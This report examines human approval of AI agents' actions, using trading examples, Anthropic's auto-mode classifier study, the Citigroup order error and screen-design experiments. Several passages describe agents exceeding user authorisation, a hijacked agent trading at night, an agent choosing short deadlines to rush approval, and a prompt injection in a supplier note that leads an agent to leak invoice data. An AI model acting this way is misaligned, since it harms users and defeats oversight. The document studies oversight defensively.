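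When approving a bad order costs far more than rejecting a good one, a reviewer should sometimes reject a request that is probably fine. For the $100,000 purchase, rejection was the cheaper default whenever the chance of a bad order exceeded 0.4%. At 7.5%, the reviewer should reject the request or at least look into it.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on a search task with 60 people. If the explanation is right, a reviewer whose mind is wandering may not notice a request's unusual size.

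Bad orders also come in many kinds, each rarer than bad orders as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches orders with extra zeros may still miss the one order in a thousand that lacks its protective option.

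### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before many of its actions. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews those actions and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing this classifier with human reviewers.

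A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

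| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall. A human reviewer may therefore be a weak backup for an automated check, because the cases the check misses may also be harder for a person to spot.

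Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of each command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

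Even the 17% is low, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses. The command was the only danger planted in the session, which made it a rare target, and some testers may not have understood it. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "developers" in a chart caption, but doesn't report how familiar they were with such commands.

The classifier's 89% catch rate isn't fixed either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant prompts don't make people act safely, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

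Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Small permissions and large plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. They also avoid the individual prompts by switching permission checks off. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started that way.

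These figures suggest that people engage more with approval requests when the requests are less frequent and cover larger decisions. A user can compare a plan's purpose with what she wanted, but a single command may make sense only as one step among many. In trading, the equivalent would be reviewing a strategy or a weekly budget instead of each purchase. Zhang's AllPath deployment fits this pattern, since the operator rejected two of six strategy changes but only one of twelve stock orders.

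However, users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a revision. The 39% is therefore evidence that people respond to plans, but not that they would catch a harmful step in one. A mistake in a plan can also do more damage, because one approval covers everything that follows.

Asking people for approval less often may not help on its own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another 35 first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They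 saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions.

The people who set rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group late in recruitment and without randomisation, so the size of the gap is less certain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful answers.

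### Does this apply to trading and payments?

Anthropic's 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of the share of bad orders a trading reviewer would catch. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, and nothing they approved could hurt them. An investor deciding whether to spend $100,000 of her own savings has a strong reason to read the request. She may also see far fewer requests. AllPath's operator reviewed fewer than two orders a week, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 prompts in one session.

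Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and a low score for human reviewers supported that change. It chose the task, the dangerous commands and the comparison. The raw counts are useful, but no independent group has repeated the experiment.

Other differences suggest that people reviewing trades may do worse than the testers. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a bad trade often looks like a good one. The testers also knew that they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than people working alone. High stakes don't stop people from missing rare targets, since the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when they believed that patients' lives depended on their work.

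Yan's simulated day included small payments, which makes it somewhat closer to finance, though again no real money was at risk. Of the people who decided on every action, 35% approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts were in plain language and seven of the 18 actions were bad, which gave them good reason to keep looking.

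The clearest evidence from finance comes from trade surveillance, where software flags possible market manipulation for staff to investigate. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of these alerts are false, so an analyst who closed every alert unread would nearly always be right.

According to Cboe BYX's *Disciplinary Decision* (2025), software at the broker Velocity Clearing produced nearly 150,000 alerts between December 2019 and June 2023. The firm closed more than 147,000 of them without investigation, and staff often closed hundreds or thousands in a day. Velocity settled with several exchanges and FINRA for a total of $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

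The alerts averaged about 165 per trading day. At six minutes each, reviewing them properly would have taken more than 16 hours a day, the work of at least two full-time analysts. Cboe BYX blames the lack of staff, guidance and training as well as the volume. The case therefore shows that routine dismissal happens in finance, but it offers little evidence of how well a trained person with enough time would do. Nobody can calculate a detection rate, because the number of genuine alerts among the 147,000 is unknown.

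Fraud review has a similar gap. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that human analysts refuse 85% of the fraudulent payments flagged by software when a criminal has taken over an account, and 55% when a criminal has tricked the customer into paying. The six-minute median for each case is also an assumption. No published experiment appears to have planted bad orders in a real trading queue and counted how many the reviewers caught. Until a firm runs one, it can only test its plans against a wide range of detection rates.

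### What the timeout adds

Let *e* be the share of requests that expire unread, and *d* the share of bad requests that the reviewer catches among those she answers. If bad requests are as likely to expire as good ones, a default-reject gate stops this share of the bad ones:

*e* + (1 − *e*)*d*

If 30% of requests expire and the reviewer matches Anthropic's testers by catching 13.6% of the bad requests they review, the gate stops 30% + 70% × 13.6%, or 39.5%, of bad requests. If expired requests were approved instead, it would stop only 9.5%.

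The difference between the two defaults is always *e*, no matter how careful the reviewer is. The other 60.5% of bad requests go through because a person approved them, and the timeout can't affect those. The table applies the formula to other detection rates:

| Share of bad requests the reviewer catches | None expire | 10% expire | 30% expire | 30% expire, but silence means approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
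| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 5% | 14.5% | 33.5% | 3.5% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 13.6% | 22.2% | 39.5% | 9.5% |
| 59.6% (Yan's per-action reviewers) | 59.6% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 41.7% |
| 70% (radiologists at work) | 70% | 73% | 79% | 49% |

The gate seems to improve across a row because the timeout rejects more bad requests as the reviewer answers less often, but it rejects more good requests too. If she never answered, the gate would stop every request, good or bad. When 30% of requests expire, the timeout discards 30% of the good ones.

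If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, the timeout cancels about 3 of them along with 297 good ones, and the reviewer catches about one of the remaining 7. If she approves every good request she reads, 693 good orders and about 6 bad ones go through. The share of bad orders falls only from 1% to 0.87%, entirely because of the reviewer. The timeout cuts losses mainly by making the agent trade less.

Reminders can therefore let more bad orders through. If alerts cut the share of requests that expire from 30% to 10% but the reviewer is no more careful, the share of bad requests stopped falls from 39.5% to 22.2%. To keep it at 39.5%, she would have to catch about 33% of the bad requests she answers instead of 13.6%. Reminders also let more good trades through, so they may still be worthwhile, depending on what each kind of mistake costs.

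Resubmissions weaken the timeout further. If the agent can resubmit each expired request once, with the same chances the second time, the gate stops only 21.4% of bad orders. If the agent can keep asking until somebody answers, the figure falls to 13.6%, because the timeout then only delays orders. Resubmission also helps good requests, with a single retry cutting the share lost from 30% to 9%.

The formula understates the timeout's value when bad requests are more likely than good ones to arrive while the reviewer is away, for example when a hijacked agent submits orders at night. It also treats *d* as fixed, although a deadline may change how carefully people read.

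### Why a high approval rate proves little

When few requests are bad, a firm can't get a good estimate of *d* from the approval rate in its log. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, and one who approves without reading approves 100%. Good checks in code narrow this gap further by removing obvious mistakes before they reach the queue.

Short runs are even less informative. When 1% of requests are bad, there is a 37% chance that a run of 100 contains no bad ones, and the perfect reviewer should then approve them all. Hsu and colleagues' test for genuine human approval, which checks the log for edits and rejections, could wrongly classify her as someone who approves by reflex.

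Their test also includes how long reviewers take, but a quick decision can still be a careful one. Yan's per-action reviewers averaged about eight seconds a decision and still blocked most of the unrequested actions. Reviewers may be able to reject a lounge pass in that time, but not assess an options trade.

For the same reason, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic reads it as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but also says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The planted command is much stronger evidence, because Anthropic knew in advance that it should be rejected. AllPath's operator never faced such a test, so their approvals don't show whether they would have caught a bad order.

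## What happens when an approval is rushed?

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary entered an order for $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million. The trader cleared two warning screens in at most 40 seconds and released sell orders worth $196 billion. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm £33.88 million, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £27.77 million.

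### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked the firm to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader was building a basket of European shares to hedge part of the resulting position. The order screen had one field for size in dollars and another for size in index units. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

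At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without reading the rest of the warnings. A final confirmation screen then showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders began to reach the firm's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader can't have spent more than 40 seconds on the two screens together.

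| Stage | Stock orders | Notional value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

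Little of the $189 billion reached the market in just under 14 minutes because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close. The firm lost $48 million.

The notices use different counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block warnings, while the FCA counts 58 orders that hard blocks stopped. The system had two hard limits for each order, $2 billion and 200 million shares, and an order that broke both produced two warnings. Seven orders presumably did so. An FCA press summary (2024) gives the total blocked as $255 billion, which includes seven other orders that the trading system refused because of missing data and closed markets.

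### Why the checks failed

The trader did check the size of the basket, but in a field that showed the wrong value. This field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's previous closing price. The data feed that supplied the price was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

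The same missing data weakened the most relevant warning. London had a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, and it did trigger. But the warning was at the bottom of the list and showed a message that the software couldn't find a value. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens of warnings to reach it, and read about 18 warnings a second to get through all 711 in 40 seconds.

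The final confirmation showed about $196 billion, so missing data doesn't explain why the trader accepted that figure. Neither notice gives a reason, and neither reports that the trader was short of time. Approval fatigue may have contributed. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed the same kind of pop-up and missed a real problem, which caused a minor loss. That trader told the firm that the pop-up appeared frequently because of issues with market data and price limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's internal auditors had already reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

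The same person requested and approved the trade. The trader reached the confirmation screen believing that the basket was worth $58 million, and one field seemed to confirm it. A separate reviewer wouldn't have had that belief and might have asked why a routine hedge was worth $196 billion. The reviewer would still have needed to know the purpose of the trade, and the software had no record of a $58 million target because the trader had entered that number as a quantity.

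Other people could have stopped the orders once they were running. The desk that monitored the algorithm was on scheduled leave, and another desk had taken over its duties at 08:48. Within six seconds of the first orders arriving, the system generated 284 alerts for orders above $25 million. The covering desk didn't escalate them. As prices fell, it called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, but didn't connect the fall to the firm's own orders.

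A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the orders had stopped, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by accident. At 09:07 they opened a risk system to check a colleague's work, expecting to see a long position of $1.075 billion. It showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10:30.

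### Which timeout would have helped?

A default-reject timeout on the pop-up would have made no difference, because the trader answered it almost at once. Even argo-trading's 30-second limit could at most have made the trader re-enter the basket and check it against the same misleading field.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. The New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. That limit was about 70 times the order the trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one they entered, so it didn't need to be precise. London added the same block 11 days after the error. According to the FCA, a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume would also have cancelled the whole basket. The firm already applied this block to orders that bypassed the algorithm.

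A hard block should reject any basket it can't value. London's soft block triggered even though the software couldn't value the basket. A hard block that treated the missing value as zero, or used the price of −1, would have let the $444 billion basket through.

A timeout could have helped at the monitoring desk. The 284 alerts notified staff of the orders but didn't hold them, so the orders went ahead when nobody responded. If the system had held the basket until the desk released it, and cancelled it after ten minutes without an answer, the covering desk's inaction would have stopped all $189 billion. The system would have to send a single request for the whole basket, because 284 separate requests would take about three hours at Hossain and colleagues' median of 38.6 seconds each. The covering desk might also have released the basket without looking, and the second gate would then have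 failed in the same way as the first.

### How time pressure changes reliance on automated advice

The Citigroup trader was quick but not necessarily under pressure. Experiments can separate speed from pressure by giving some people less time than others. The experiment most similar to an approval window is reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a visible ten-second countdown.

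The researchers measured how far each expert moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. The average was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it. The difference is modest but would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017).

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 assessments with the timer and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. But the mistakes were larger with the timer, where the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points without it. With only 19 cases on each side, the gap could easily be smaller or larger in a repeat. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, not because a clock is running. A reviewer with a long approval queue is in the same position.

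Time pressure over a longer period seems to have a similar effect. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated that the tools saved the one-hour group 45% of the steps they would have needed without AI, compared with 31% for the four-hour group. The one-hour group also copied more of the AI's output directly and questioned it less.

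Developers in the two groups reported almost the same mental effort, so asking reviewers whether they feel rushed may not reveal a problem. The study is weaker as independent evidence that pressure increases reliance, because the researchers assumed that it does and used that assumption to test their new measure.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose answers were sometimes deliberately wrong. In one experiment with 485 people, half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Time pressure lowered accuracy overall. Correct advice made up for some of that loss, while faulty advice reduced accuracy whether or not people were rushed.

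Extra time alone therefore didn't protect people from wrong answers. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer helped more, raising the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Traders have more at stake, but they may wait weeks to learn whether an approval was a mistake, and sometimes they never find out.

Other results are mixed:

- *Advice shown first.* In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under pressure relied too much on AI advice that they saw before making their own decision. An approval gate always presents advice this way, because the request is the agent's recommendation.
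- *More time, more agreement.* *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's when they had more time.
- *Longer deliberation.* In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer resisted wrong advice more often, but they also rejected more good advice. They chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have been the cause. Those with more at stake tended to defer to wrong advice more, not less.
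- *Bonuses and penalties.* *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Pressure, including a bonus for correct answers within a time limit, improved their use of AI advice in some conditions and worsened it in others.

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* used the task most like investing. Its 348 participants evaluated startups with or without a language model and with or without time pressure. Both factors changed how they thought about the startups, but neither significantly affected how well they predicted outcomes.

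These studies make it plausible that a rushed reviewer will lean further towards the agent's view, but they don't provide a figure that a trading firm could use. The tasks also differed, since most participants had to produce an estimate or an answer, whereas a reviewer only has to say yes or no. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with agents described approving actions and checking only whether the final result worked, but the result of a trade is known only after the money has been committed.

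### Does a countdown encourage people to approve?

As the timer runs down, a reviewer may approve a purchase request she hasn't finished reading, because missing a gain feels worse than taking a risk. But if she is still undecided, she can safely let the request expire.

Online shops seem to expect time pressure to make people say yes. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, found 393 countdown timers and classified them as a way to hurry customers into buying. Their popularity doesn't prove that they work, and *The Time is Ticking* (2023), which tested misleading timers on 245 people in a simulated shop, describes their effect on buying as largely unknown.

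Some shoppers resist time pressure. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals* describes an experiment in which many people offered 30% off pizza for one day only wondered what was wrong with the product. The researchers believe that shoppers recognise a countdown as a sales tactic. A reviewer has less reason to be suspicious of a timer that her own firm set. She should be more suspicious if the agent can choose the deadline, since it could use a short one to get a trade approved without much scrutiny.

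An experiment described by the London School of Economics is a closer match to a default-reject timeout, because offers expired if people didn't accept them in time. People chose from a series of prices, one of which might be available only briefly. The researchers found no evidence that a wish to avoid regret made people more likely to take the time-limited offer. Instead, people tended to avoid risk, more so when they had plenty of time.

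In that experiment, taking the offer was the cautious choice, because continuing to search risked a worse price. At an approval gate, the cautious choice is to let a request for a speculative purchase expire but to approve a stop-loss sale. The same dislike of risk could therefore make a reviewer slower to approve speculative purchases and quicker to approve stop-loss sales, and a countdown might weaken both tendencies.

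Even a small loss of care can cancel the benefit of the timeout. Suppose a reviewer would catch 59.6% of bad requests with no deadline, like Yan's per-action reviewers. If a deadline causes 10% of requests to expire, the gate stops more bad requests than before only if she still catches at least 55% of those she answers. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the deadline would help unless her rate fell below 4%. A countdown is therefore riskier for a gate with a careful reviewer, because a smaller drop in her catch rate cancels the benefit.

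A firm could measure how a visible countdown affects approvals by giving two groups of reviewers the same deadline, showing the countdown to only one group, and planting bad orders in both queues. A third group with no deadline would show whether the time limit itself changes decisions. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered a related trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, but its main hypotheses concern how many tasks people attempt and what they would pay for AI help.

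Everyday use won't produce much evidence either, since most of the agent harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* have no approval deadline. A study would need about 385 planted orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. At the rate that stock orders reached AllPath's queue, collecting that many would take more than four years, even if every order were a plant.

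## Which designs keep reviewers attentive and informed?

A reviewer can judge the $100,000 purchase only from what her screen shows, and many approval screens show very little. Some coding agents show the command awaiting approval but not what it would do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A trading agent's request to "run the weekly rebalance" creates the same problem, because the reviewer can't tell which orders she would be approving.

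A better request card states the order and its effects. This one is for the running example at 10:04, when the price has slipped to $49.90:

| Line on the card | What it displays |
|---|---|
| Action | Buy 2,000 shares at $50.00 or less, for at most $100,000 |
| Price now | $49.90, down 0.2% since the agent's request at 10:00 |
| Holding afterwards | 3,000 shares worth $149,700, up from 1,000 worth $49,900 |
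| Your limit | No more than $200,000 in one stock |
| Loss if the stock falls 30% | $29,940 on the new shares, $44,910 on the whole holding |
| Deadline | 10:10, six minutes from now |
| If you reject | No order goes out, and the agent can't request this trade again today |
| If you don't answer | No order goes out, and the agent may ask once more |

The last two lines matter most for exits. If the agent wanted to sell the 1,000 shares, the card should include a warning that without approval the account keeps them and loses $5,000 for every $5 fall in the price.

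The loss line should state a scenario, because the volatility formula would make the order look too safe. For a stock with 30% annual volatility, a three-standard-deviation fall in one day is under 6%, or about $5,700 on this order. Stocks sometimes fall much further on bad news. The 30% is a judgment, so the card shows it and the reviewer can disagree with it.

The software should fill in these lines from its own records, since the agent may be mistaken or hijacked. The agent's reason for the trade should appear further down, so that the reviewer reads the facts first. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. That would be tedious for every order but reasonable for the largest ones.

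*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving reviewers approve, reject and modify buttons. The modify button would let the reviewer cut the purchase to 500 shares without waiting for the agent to submit a new request. The software should treat her edit as a new version of the order and repeat its checks.

The full record behind a request is usually too long for a notification. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for developers, recommends storing the agent's reasoning and data sources where the reviewer can open them, and arranging them so the main factors stand out.

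### What happened when reviewers saw more

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported an experiment comparing four approval screens. They divided 80 volunteers equally among the screens, and each volunteer decided on 12 requests from a simulated agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Six of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
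|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, rather than from summarizing them. The summary combined the relevant facts from the log into a statement of what the action would do, without adding new ones. After adjusting for factors such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the summary cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may not have reduced unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger,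 at an estimated five seconds or so per decision.

Reviewers also rejected more harmless requests as the screens became more detailed, although that difference could be due to chance. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad, replacing the short description with the summary would, at the rates in the table, stop about three more bad requests and block about 58 more good ones. The change would save money if a bad order costs more than about 19 times as much as a missed good one. In the earlier comparison of defaults, a bad speculative purchase cost 250 times as much as a missed good one.

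A trading firm might see a smaller benefit. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a strong reason to keep reading. The two most detailed screens also took more mental effort, with workload scores of about 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description. Reviewers who rarely see bad orders might stop making that effort.

The experiment also didn't include any false summaries. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident summary with a mistake in it could mislead people who trust it. They recommend linking every claim to the records behind it and showing when evidence is missing. In 2022, by contrast, Citigroup's order screen had no price for the basket and displayed −58,000,000 instead of an error.

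### How harmless steps can add up to a forbidden result

The summary is meant for requests that look fine on their own but complete something the user has forbidden. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

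The request card should also show where the money came from. Suppose an investor has told her agent never to put her house deposit into shares. On Monday the agent asks to sell the bond fund that holds the deposit, and she agrees because she wants the money in cash. On Tuesday it moves the cash to her trading account. On Wednesday it requests the $100,000 stock purchase. The account has enough cash and the order is within every limit, but the purchase would spend the deposit. The card should tell her, "This order would use the money from your bond fund, which you set aside for a house deposit."

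To produce that line, the software has to track where the cash came from, which is difficult once it mixes with other money. Hossain and colleagues' software cautiously treats a new file as if it may contain material from everything that went into it. A similar rule for cash would protect an amount equal to the deposit. If the account held $150,000, including the $100,000 deposit, the card would warn about any purchase above $50,000.

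A one-sentence summary may not be enough when a violation depends on links across several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead, but they haven't tested either.

### Would fewer, larger decisions help?

Another way to show reviewers combined effects is to ask for one decision on the whole set, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. If a weekly rebalance involves 12 orders, the reviewer could see a single request with the account's holdings before and after. She could then notice that the orders together would put half the account in one industry, which she couldn't tell from any single order. But she could miss one bad order among 11 good ones, so she should be able to remove individual orders from the batch. Each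 order still needs its own price limit.

Standing rules go further, since the user decides once and the software applies that decision to every later case. In Yan's August 2026 experiment with 113 people, those who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's unrequested activity than those who approved each action, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap was 25 points when Yan excluded people who joined after random assignment had ended, but that left only 16 people in the rule-setting group.

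The 35 people who set rules faced 245 unrequested actions in total, and these went three ways:

| Rule that applied | Unrequested actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The "never" and "allow" rules, which settled decisions in advance, together blocked 67% of the actions they covered, twice the share that people blocked when asked. People chose their own rules, so this doesn't prove that firmer rules would have protected everyone. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

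People didn't always follow their own earlier preferences either. Before the simulation, Yan asked participants about examples of what the agent might do. Participants' "ask" rules later sent them 56 unrequested actions for approval that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. The group that set rules felt as much in control as the others, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal this weakness.

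A useful standing rule for an investment account would be "never sell an option without protection" or "allow up to $5,000 a week in these five funds". A rule like "ask me about options" is less useful because it only sends requests to the approval gate, where the reviewer may be tired or in a hurry.

Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues caution that people may approve repeatedly because of fatigue or delivery pressure rather than trust. A rule learned from those approvals would build that carelessness into future approvals. AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to a specific action or resource, making it easy to withdraw, and either excluding high-risk operations or requiring users to reconfirm permission for them at set intervals.

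### Screening requests before a person sees them

Automated screening can reduce the number of requests without asking users to predict every case. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan compares two hypothetical screening systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500. The second system's reviewer may be clicking "approve" automatically by the time a malicious request arrives, even though that system looks more cautious.

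A reviewer can therefore stop more bad orders with a selective screen that misses some of them than with a broad screen that flags them all. Suppose an agent proposes ten bad orders a day. A selective screen sends the reviewer 50 requests a day, including six of the bad orders. She has time to read carefully, so she catches 60% of the bad orders she sees and stops 3.6 a day on average. A broad screen sends her 500 requests, including all ten bad orders. If her catch rate drops to 20%, she stops an average of only two. The broad screen would do better only if she caught more than 36% of them.

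How well a design works depends on how well its screening picks out bad orders. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), by Wang, Li and Tian, compares several ways to reduce interruptions. Approving a whole plan or session reduces fatigue but gives the agent more freedom. The only published design they found with strong results for both usefulness and security adjusts its screening to the risk of each action. None of the commercial systems they surveyed had adopted it. Another kind of screening, Anthropic's classifier, blocked 89% of the planted commands in the company's own experiment.

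A language model is risky as the only screen, because text that misleads the agent may also mislead the screen. AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final classification, with a model's output as an optional input. For a trading gate, the rules could send a request to a person if the order is large, the payee is new or the agent's activity is unusual for that time of day.

The software behind Hossain and colleagues' summary can also screen an agent's actions. In simulated office tasks, it flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. When it blocked whatever it flagged or couldn't assess, one agent carried out 6 unsafe actions in 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104.

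The software relied heavily on its record of earlier steps. With full records, it caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on several steps. It caught only 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed the record of what had built up over the task, and 51 when data was missing. The design assumes that the software can monitor everything the agent does, which may be unrealistic for an investor with accounts at several brokers.

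Hossain and colleagues propose that software should block clear violations and send people the cases it can't assess, with a note of what evidence is missing. The note gives the reviewer something specific to find out. In the house-deposit example, the card might read, "The software couldn't trace the source of $100,000 of this cash."

### When does a second approver help?

Two of Citigroup's best-known payment errors got past several people. In August 2020 its subsidiary Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million. According to the trial court's 2021 opinion, one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a manager gave final approval. They had to set three fields in the software to keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but all three believed that setting one was enough.

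Some lenders refused to return about $500 million of the money. An appeals court sided with Citibank two years later (*2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022), and the bank settled with all ten lenders that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*).

The other error was larger but did less harm. Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* that Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. The payments had become stuck after a sanctions check, so an employee entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee didn't delete. A second official also missed the error, although the payment wasn't due for processing until the next morning.

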